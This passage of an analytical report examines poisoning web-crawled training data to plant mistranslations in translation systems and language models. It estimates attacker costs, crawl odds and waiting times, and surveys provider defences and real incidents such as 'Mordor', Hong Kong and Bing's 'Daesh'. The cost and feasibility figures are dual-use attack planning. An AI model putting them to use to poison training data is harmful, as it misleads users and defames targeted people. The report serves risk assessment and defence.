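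Language models have made the writing almost free. DeepSeek charges $0.28 per million output tokens for V4-Flash and $0.87 for V4-Pro. Even the version with 5,819 page pairs needs only about 6 million words across the two languages. At two tokens a word, V4-Flash would produce them for less than $4 and V4-Pro for about $11. Invented pages may not pass at the same rate as real ones, though. The 35.2 per cent pass rate comes from real news pages, and nobody has repeated the trial with invented ones.

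An attack on a rare name is cheaper still. One domain with ten page pairs would cost about $12. If each such site had an independent chance c of entering the crawl, the chance that at least one of s sites did so would be

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − c)^s.

An attacker who wanted a 90 per cent chance overall would need 22 sites, costing about $260, if c were 10 per cent, or 230 sites, costing about $2,700, if c were 1 per cent. These costs cover only getting enough text into the crawl to affect the small system.

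The prices do not support the description "highly costly", at least in money. The table omits labour, and it also omits links from other websites, which Xu and colleagues mention an attacker might buy to attract a crawler.

An attacker who posts comments on other people's pages doesn't have to pay for hosting, but has to make many attempts. At the inclusion rate of 0.13 per cent that Graf and colleagues estimated, getting 2,048 documents into the training data would take about 1.6 million attempts. They think automated commenting could make the 100,000 to 1 million attempts that they allow for 250 documents, but they don't estimate the cost of the accounts, the blocked attempts or running the operation.

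### Waiting without feedback

An attacker can pay to publish text, but can then only wait for a crawl to collect it and for the developer to mine it, train on it and release a new system. Of these steps, only the public crawls have a known timetable. Google Cloud's *Overview of the Cloud Translation API* says only that Google updates the Basic edition on a "semi-regular cadence" as more training data and better techniques become available. An outsider can't tell from this when the next update is due, or whether it will use any newly crawled text.

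Suppose a developer retrains every T months and each new version has a chance s of learning the mistranslation. The average wait is then

expected wait = T / s.

If the developer retrains once a year and the text has a one-in-five chance of getting into each version, the attacker would wait five years on average. Both inputs are invented, since nobody outside the developer knows the real values. The formula also probably underestimates the wait, because whatever kept the text out of one version may well keep it out of the next.

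Keeping the 21 domains of the middle version while waiting would cost only $230 a year. The delay itself is a bigger problem for the attacker than the fees. A mistranslation meant to influence an election is useless if the new system comes out too late. Delay also weakens attacks on new names, because ordinary news coverage may supply hundreds of correct translations before the developer retrains.

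Once the developer releases a new version, testing whether the attack worked costs almost nothing. Google Cloud's free monthly allowance would cover about 3,300 sentences of 150 characters, far more than the 256 that Xu and colleagues used to test the refugee phrase. A positive result would be clear enough, but after a negative one the attacker wouldn't know whether the filter rejected the text, the developer left it out, clean instances outweighed it or later training erased its effect. The attacker could check whether Common Crawl's public archive holds the pages, but couldn't do the same for a private crawl or a private training set.

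Testing the attack on a substitute model removes only some of this doubt. Google Cloud charges $45 an hour, up to $300 per job, to train a custom model on a customer's own sentence pairs. Such a test resembles fine-tuning, where poison is much more effective, so it would lead an attacker to overestimate what planted web text can do in a much larger training set.

None of the estimates accounts for the removal of near-duplicates. Sentences produced in bulk about one subject tend to resemble each other, and some developers may delete sentence pairs that are nearly the same as others. If this removed half of the attacker's pairs, the attacker would have to publish twice as many.

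The attacker also risks discovery. New domains attract little attention, given that Verisign processed 11.5 million new .com and .net registrations in the first quarter of 2026. The text on them is easier to notice. In the $50 version, three websites repeat the same false translation thousands of times, and a developer could stop the attack by blocking all three. With one instance per page pair, the attack would survive the loss of a few sites, but it costs about fifty times as much and leaves more evidence. That evidence can last, because a public archive keeps its copies after the attacker takes the websites down.

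### Who could bear these costs?

An individual could afford any of the versions in the price table. The main obstacle would be getting the site crawled, followed by the long wait for a result that may never come. Someone with a new bilingual website has no easy way to improve those odds, and a person who wants to cause harm for amusement or revenge may not persist for several years. Someone who already owns an established bilingual site would be in a much better position.

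A company could more easily afford to spread the text over many sites and wait. One example from Xu and colleagues is a system that translates "poor 1Phone" as "great 1Phone", an error a phone maker might want. But for most companies, the risk of discovery probably matters more than the expense. A company that benefited from such an error would be an obvious suspect, and it could lose its reputation and customers. It also could not schedule the benefit or measure it reliably, and it could buy advertising instead.

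A state could easily afford even the $28,000 version. A government that already runs news sites in several languages would also have less trouble getting its text crawled, and it could leave that text online for years without needing an early result. It still could not control how much of the text a developer keeps or what the system learns from it. The targets most likely to interest it, such as a foreign president, also tend to have thousands of correct translations in a large training set. Its main constraint would be producing enough distinct, plausible text to outweigh them, especially in widely used languages. In a language with little text online, a single news site could supply enough.

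## How exposed are large translation providers, and has it happened?

*Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that people translate about a trillion words a month with Google's tools. At 25 words per sentence, that is 40 billion sentences. Suppose one language pair accounts for 1 per cent of them and a politician's name appears in one sentence in a million. An attack that added an insult to every mention of the name in that pair would then affect about 400 translated sentences a month.

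To plant such an error, an attacker has to get text into training data that most large providers keep private.

### What providers disclose about their training data

Google has not published the training set behind Google Translate. In 2014 it opened a forum for volunteer translators and explained in the forum's FAQ that Translate learned from translated text on the web and from users' corrections, according to eWeek's *Google Asks Language Lovers to Help Refine Translate Services*. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) describes some later experiments in more detail. Google's researchers collected web text in more than 1,500 languages. Many of these had no usable sentence pairs, so the system learned them by filling in missing words in monolingual text, and used sentence pairs in other languages to learn how to translate. Google added 24 languages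 to Translate this way in 2022. An attacker targeting such a language would have to poison monolingual data.

*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an open translation model that Google released in January 2026. For languages with less data, Google used sentence pairs produced by people, taken from SMOL, which covers 123 languages, and GATITOS, which covers 170. An outsider with a website can't easily add to these collections. But Google built the model from Gemma 3, a general language model trained partly on web documents that Google has not released, so planted text could have entered at that earlier stage. According to Google's *TranslateGemma*, the company also trained the model on nearly 500 further language pairs for which it did not yet have confirmed test results.

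Meta has published more about its methods. In 2022, its No Language Left Behind project described how it mined 1.1 billion new sentence pairs from web text, and Alastruey and colleagues describe the sources of its newer 1,600-language systems. An attacker could learn a lot from these papers about how Meta collects and filters text. But the papers don't establish which model translates Facebook and Instagram posts today, or what data Meta trained it on.

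Mozilla is the most open of the large providers. It publishes the training code for Firefox's translation models, with settings that list the public corpora for each language pair. The pipeline trains on sentence pairs filtered with Bicleaner AI and on back-translated monolingual text, so in principle it is exposed to both kinds of poisoning.

DeepL, which grew out of the translation search engine Linguee, says its crawlers look for translations on the web and assess their quality. It has released neither the text nor the rules for assessing it. Microsoft doesn't publish the training data for its Translator service either. Its researchers have reported experiments on public competition data, but these are poor evidence of what data the product uses.

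Outsiders don't know which websites supply the training text for Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and DeepL, how strictly the companies filter it, how often they crawl again or how much weight they give each source. Outsiders also can't count the clean instances of a phrase in the training data, which is the figure an attacker would most need.

An open pipeline gives attackers this information. *DIETA* (2026) describes an Italian-English research system trained on about 353 million back-translated sentences, 208.5 million of them from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. It names the models that translated each part of the data. An attacker could run one of these models to check whether it drops a particular insult, but would need a substitute to test a private system. Openness also helps defenders, because anyone who notices a strange translation can search the same corpora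 for its source, which only the provider can do with a closed system.

Large companies have known about the risk for years. Slator's *Amazon, Twitter, Facebook Machine Translation Research* reports that Facebook, Twitter and Amazon employees helped write the 2021 back-translation study. They warned that poisoning attacks could damage translation providers' reputations or have legal consequences for them. It is unclear what defences their employers adopted afterwards.

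### How far language models have replaced older systems

Google Translate began in 2006 with statistical models and moved to neural networks in 2016, according to Yao. On 12 December 2025, Google began using its Gemini language models to translate text between English and nearly 20 other languages, starting in the United States and India. Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* confirms the date. The upgrade did not include most of the almost 250 languages that Translate covers.

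Google also added a menu for choosing between a more accurate model and a faster one. 9to5Google's *Google Translate adding model picker for ‘Advanced’ or ‘Fast’ translations* quotes Google's note that the advanced model works "only in select languages". In September 2026, the Japanese blogger 石井 (2026) found a similar choice between "advanced" and "classic" models in the Android app in Japan, as described in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*. He had not yet seen it on the web or on iPhones, and Google had not announced an expansion of Gemini text translation beyond the United States and India.

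Speech translation has moved faster. Qazinform's *Google speeds up Gemini voice and live translation* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Google was releasing a new Gemini model worldwide for live speech translation in more than 70 languages.

Google's business customers can also choose between old and new systems, and Google has a practical reason to keep the old one. Google Cloud's *Translate text* lists 189 languages for the older neural system and 19 for a translation model based on Gemini, although the second figure predates an expansion planned for April 2025. The older system takes about a tenth of a second and is up to 20 times faster than Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model.

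Other companies also differ in how far they have adopted large language models for translation. In a 2025 preview, Microsoft began letting customers of its cloud translation service choose between its own neural system and OpenAI's GPT-4o models. DeepL introduced a translation service based on its own language model in 2024. It said that it had trained the model on years of proprietary data and that language experts had helped tutor it. Firefox uses small models of the older kind because they have to run on the user's computer.

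Older translation systems and those built with language models are not always clearly separate. Google said in 2024 that its PaLM 2 language model had helped it add 110 languages to Translate, so a language model may have helped develop translation even for languages without the "advanced" option. Alastruey and colleagues built one of their systems by adapting Llama 3 to translation and the other by combining a Llama-based component with the older design.

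### Do the older results apply to language models?

All four translation studies tested attacks on encoder–decoder systems, in which one part processes the source sentence and another writes the translation. Their results still apply most directly to Firefox and to the many languages that Google's classic system handles.

Most language models have only a decoder. They treat a sentence and its translation as one continuous text, z, and learn to predict each token from the ones before it:

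P(z) = Π P(zₜ | z₁ … zₜ₋₁).

The model is trained with the same objective on news articles, code and bilingual pages, so a false translation can reach it without a parallel data miner.

The back-translation attack should work similarly on *DIETA*, a decoder-only model. Its developers trained it on machine-translated sentences paired with sentences from the web, with a label before each to identify the language. If a reverse model dropped an insult, the pair would be just as false as in an encoder–decoder system. Nobody has tested how strongly such pairs would affect *DIETA*.

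The numbers of poison instances are much less likely to apply to language models. A language model's training data may include thousands of pages that translate a word correctly, as well as pages that use it correctly in each language separately. The model may also be trained on a poisoned page only once, whereas Xu and colleagues trained their small system on each one 30 times. But the better translation systems in their tests were easier to poison.

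The backdoor experiments on language models, including the 250-document attack and the cross-language tests by Li and colleagues and others, don't settle how exposed large translation providers are, because none of them tested whether an attack could change the translation of an ordinary word that the model already translated well.

Gemini-based translation might also make an attack harder to measure. Google Cloud advertises its translation language model as "far more likely to significantly rewrite a sentence" than other models to make it sound more natural. Xu and colleagues counted only the exact malicious wording, so they would miss a harmful paraphrase such as "keep refugees out". A developer comparing the output with a reference translation would also find many harmless differences and could miss a malicious one among them.

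### What protects a large provider

Common words are well protected because they appear in so much correct text. In Xu and colleagues' large training set, "immigrant" appeared in about one sentence pair in 3,000. At the same frequency, a provider with 2 billion pairs would have about 670,000 clean instances. To match the ratio of poison to clean instances that gave a 53 per cent success rate in the large experiment, the attacker would need about 215,000 poison instances in the training data. If the miner accepted them at the rate in the Bitextor trial, the attacker would have to publish about 610,000, even if the crawler found every page.

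This protection depends on the language pair. A provider with 2 billion German-English sentence pairs may have only a few thousand for a small language, and the German-English data does not outweigh false translations of a word that occurs only in the small language. New names are also exposed in every language until enough ordinary text mentions them. A provider that keeps crawling will collect that text, but it may collect planted text first.

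Curated data in later training is another protection. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned systems on clean data, the error almost disappeared, provided the clean data contained enough examples of the trigger. The chance that it contains none is

P(no example) = (1 − f)^M,

where f is the share of sentences with the trigger and M is the number of curated sentences, if they are a random sample. With 100,000 sentences, a provider would expect about 33 examples of a word as common as "immigrant". For a name that occurs in one sentence in a million, there would be a 90 per cent chance of having no example at all.

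Some providers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces translations and other programs score them. Training then adjusts the parameters, θ, to raise the average score,

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)],

where x is a source sentence from the training set, y is the model's translation and r is the score. This can correct a planted error only if x contains the trigger and the scoring program recognises the error. Google trained TranslateGemma this way, but it used the human-made SMOL and GATITOS data only for ordinary fine-tuning. Errors in the languages that depend on those collections may therefore have received less correction.

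Filters can remove some kinds of poison. In the No Language Left Behind project, Meta tested a filter that uses a list of toxic words and discards sentence pairs when one side has more of them than the other. It could catch an English insult with no German counterpart if the insult is on the list, but not "stop refugees", which contains no toxic words.

Tests before release have the same weakness as curated data. A random sample of 2,000 test sentences in one language pair would have about a 49 per cent chance of including "immigrant", but only a 0.2 per cent chance of including the rare name. Translate supports more than 60,000 language pairs, according to Yao. Testing each with 1,000 sentences would produce over 60 million translations, far too many for people to check.

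A provider can deliberately test important names, and customers can protect their own terms. Google Cloud lets business customers supply a glossary, a list of terms with required translations, for both its neural system and its translation language model. A company could use one to ensure its product names are translated correctly. Glossaries work less well for a phrase like "help refugees", whose correct translation depends on the sentence. They also don't protect someone who uses the free service and has no reason to suspect a particular phrase.

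Low-resource languages combine several of these weaknesses, and in one experiment poisoned data for a small language pair also affected a larger one. But a provider may rely more on human-made data for these languages, as Google did for TranslateGemma. A language's exposure depends on the mix of training data, which most providers don't disclose.

### Corrections from users

Users could once influence Google Translate without publishing a web page. From 2014, its Contribute feature let them replace a poor translation with their own. Google promised to "incorporate your corrections and over time learn your language a little better", according to Slator's *Google Translate Shuts Down Contribute*. An attacker using this route wouldn't have depended on crawling or alignment, but Google could check suggestions against one another or limit how many it accepted from one person.

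Google (2024) announced that it had turned off Contribute because its systems had improved enough to do without it. According to Slator, users can still rate a translation as good or poor and select a reason. That gives an attacker much less control than writing a replacement translation, although Google doesn't explain how it uses the ratings.

Google has also collected translations through Crowdsource, an app in which volunteers complete small tasks. According to Google's *Translate words & phrases*, these help improve Translate, Maps and other products. Volunteers work on phrases that Google supplies, so an attacker can't choose the trigger freely.

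The closest thing to a documented attack through user suggestions occurred in 2016, when Microsoft's Bing translated "Daesh", the Arabic acronym for the Islamic State group, as "Saudi Arabia". Microsoft corrected the error within hours of learning about it and apologised. Mamdouh Najjar, a Microsoft vice president in Saudi Arabia, attributed it to crowdsourced translations, according to The Independent's *Microsoft search engine Bing translates Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'*. An alternative translation could take the top position if more than 1,000 people suggested it.

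Digital Journal called the cause uncertain and described Najjar's account, that users had manipulated the service, as speculation. Nobody published the suggestions or established whether the people who made them had acted together. Even if Najjar was right, this attack would differ from poisoning web-crawled data, because a rule that promotes a popular suggestion can change an output without retraining the translation system.

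### "Mordor" and Hong Kong

In early 2016, Google Translate turned the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" into the Russian for "Mordor", the land of evil in Tolkien's novels. *Google Translate Mistakes Russia for J.R.R. Tolkein’s ‘Mordor’* (Lorenzetti, 2016) reported that it also translated "Russians" as "occupiers" and the surname of Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, as "sad little horse". Google said the errors had entered the service automatically. According to Meduza's *Spokesperson explains why Google Translate thought Russia is Tolkien’s land of evil* (2016), the company explained that Translate looked for patterns in hundreds of millions of documents.

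The Independent's *Google says Russian translation error that referred to politician as 'sad little horse' was result of a bug* suggested that people protesting against Russia's actions in Ukraine had inserted the insults, but Google did not say this. All three errors were hostile to Russia, so hostile text or user suggestions may well have been the source. But Ukrainians who called Russia "Mordor" online weren't necessarily trying to change a translation service. If Google's software learned the nickname from their jokes, the contamination would be accidental.

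The incident also happened before Translate's move to neural networks. A statistical system of that period estimated the probability of translating a phrase f as e roughly from how often it had seen them paired,

P(e | f) = count(f, e) / count(f),

and combined this with other scores, including one for how natural the output was. A false phrase pair could enter such a system as a separate entry, whereas a neural network spreads what it learns across shared parameters. Even if the errors had been deliberate, they would reveal little about how many poison instances a neural system needs.

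The second incident was in June 2019, during protests in Hong Kong against a bill to allow extradition to mainland China. Users found that Google Translate replaced "sad" with "happy" when translating "so sad to see Hong Kong become China" into Chinese. Reporters reproduced the error with a similar sentence and saw a correct translation an hour later, according to Taipei Times (2019).

Some users thought somebody had targeted the phrase. In the help-forum thread *Is Google a mouth piece for China?* (Lin, 2019), one user reported that the error occurred with Hong Kong and Tibet but not with the United States, and that it disappeared if England replaced China. The reporters, however, had found the error with some other combinations of countries or territories. Another forum member, a volunteer, guessed that malicious users had abused the crowdsourcing tools.

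Google replied in the thread that automatic systems "can sometimes make unintentional mistakes like translating a negative to a positive". It did not identify the data responsible or directly answer a user who asked whether outsiders had manipulated the service.

The mistranslation has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve an attacker. In the comments on Language Log's *Google Translate sabotage* (2019), the linguist Mark Liberman pointed out that common word sequences in the target language strongly influence translation systems. Chinese text probably contains many more sentences that welcome Hong Kong becoming part of China than sentences that regret it. A system that had just written the Chinese for "to see Hong Kong become part of China" could not go back and revise the earlier "happy", but it can favour the whole familiar sentence when it compares possible translations. An injection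 attack relies on the same tendency, so the output alone can't show whether the text that caused it was planted.

Another commenter suggested that someone might have filled crawled pages with false translations. This was possible in principle, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence for it, despite the post's title. Nobody has published evidence that establishes poisoning in either incident. Such evidence would have to show that the training data contained the false examples, that they caused the error and that someone planted them for that purpose.

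The speed of the 2019 correction also limits what outsiders can learn. Google probably didn't retrain a large system within hours, so it may have overridden that one output or changed a rule. Such a fix would remove the visible evidence but could leave the underlying cause in the system. People who have downloaded a language for offline use may also keep the error until they update their copy.

### Attempts to influence language models

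Some people publish text that they hope AI systems will absorb. Text that affects a model through its training is easy to confuse with text that a chatbot finds by searching the web while answering. Deleting the page or blocking the website can immediately stop a problem caused by web search, but poisoned training data can keep affecting a model after the page is gone.

| Attempt | What was published | Did chatbots retrieve it? | Has anyone shown an effect on training? |
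|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Millions of articles a year in many languages | Yes | No |
| False article about hot dogs | One web page | Almost certainly | No |
| Poison Fountain | Faulty data offered to web crawlers | No known case | No |

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that republish material from Russian state media and Telegram channels in dozens of languages. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few human readers, and the nonprofit suggested that they might be aimed at language models instead.

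In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. About a third of the chatbots' answers repeated the claims. Some of NewsGuard's questions assumed that a claim was true or asked the chatbot to help spread it, which would tend to raise that share. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found a much smaller effect in four chatbots. Only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the network's websites, mostly on subjects with few reliable sources.

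When an answer links to one of the network's pages, the chatbot has evidently retrieved that page. An answer without a link could come from training or from other sources that repeat the same claim. Neither study examined the models' training data or compared models trained with and without the network's articles, so neither could show that the network had poisoned the models.

The network would be a poor way to cause mistranslations even if developers trained on all of it. If it publishes a false story in Russian and translates it accurately into English, the two versions form correct sentence pairs. A translation system trained on those pairs learns to translate the story, and doesn't learn to add propaganda to other texts. The network could still do harm by supplying much of the text in a small language, or by consistently translating a politically sensitive name in a loaded way. No published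 study has measured either effect.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false page that ranked him first among journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app was repeating the claim. A company is very unlikely to crawl a page, train a model on it and release that model in a day, so Gemini must have found the page through a search. The example therefore isn't evidence of poisoned training data, despite the title, and a translation system that doesn't search the web while translating would not be affected this way.

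Poison Fountain, by contrast, explicitly targets training. According to Futurism, the project began in January 2026 and aims to get AI companies' crawlers to collect data that will damage their models. The Register, a technology news site, reported that the material included computer code with subtle errors. A source inside the project told the site that people working at major US AI companies were involved.

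Poison Fountain's supporters want to make models worse in general rather than plant a particular mistranslation. General damage probably depends on the poisoned share of the training data, and filters may recognise material from a publicly announced project. Poison Fountain is evidence that some people are motivated to poison training data and willing to try, but it has not been shown to have changed any model. Faulty code also has no obvious effect on how a system translates a name.

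The search for exploited domains in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* found no covert attack either.

### What the lack of a confirmed case means

A search for cases up to December 2026 found no deployed translation system confirmed to have been poisoned through web-crawled training data. The Bing error is the closest case in which a named company official described outside influence, but it involved user suggestions and its cause remained uncertain.

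The absence of confirmed cases is meaningful only if people would probably have noticed and identified successful attacks. If there had been n successful attacks, each with an independent chance d of public confirmation, then

P(no confirmed case) = (1 − d)^n.

Suppose d is 5 per cent. The chance of seeing no confirmed case would be about 60 per cent after ten successful attacks, but less than 1 per cent after a hundred. We don't know d. It is probably higher for a crude insult attached to a famous name, because users share screenshots of such errors, and much lower for a small change in meaning in a language with few users.

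Confirming an attack also requires tracing the bad translation to its source in the training data. Outsiders can search the public corpora behind an open system, but they depend on the provider to investigate a closed one. A provider that fixes a translation within hours may have no commercial reason to investigate further or publish what it finds. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent, conspicuous attacks on widely used languages, but much weaker evidence against rare or subtle ones, especially in languages where few people would recognise the error and report it.
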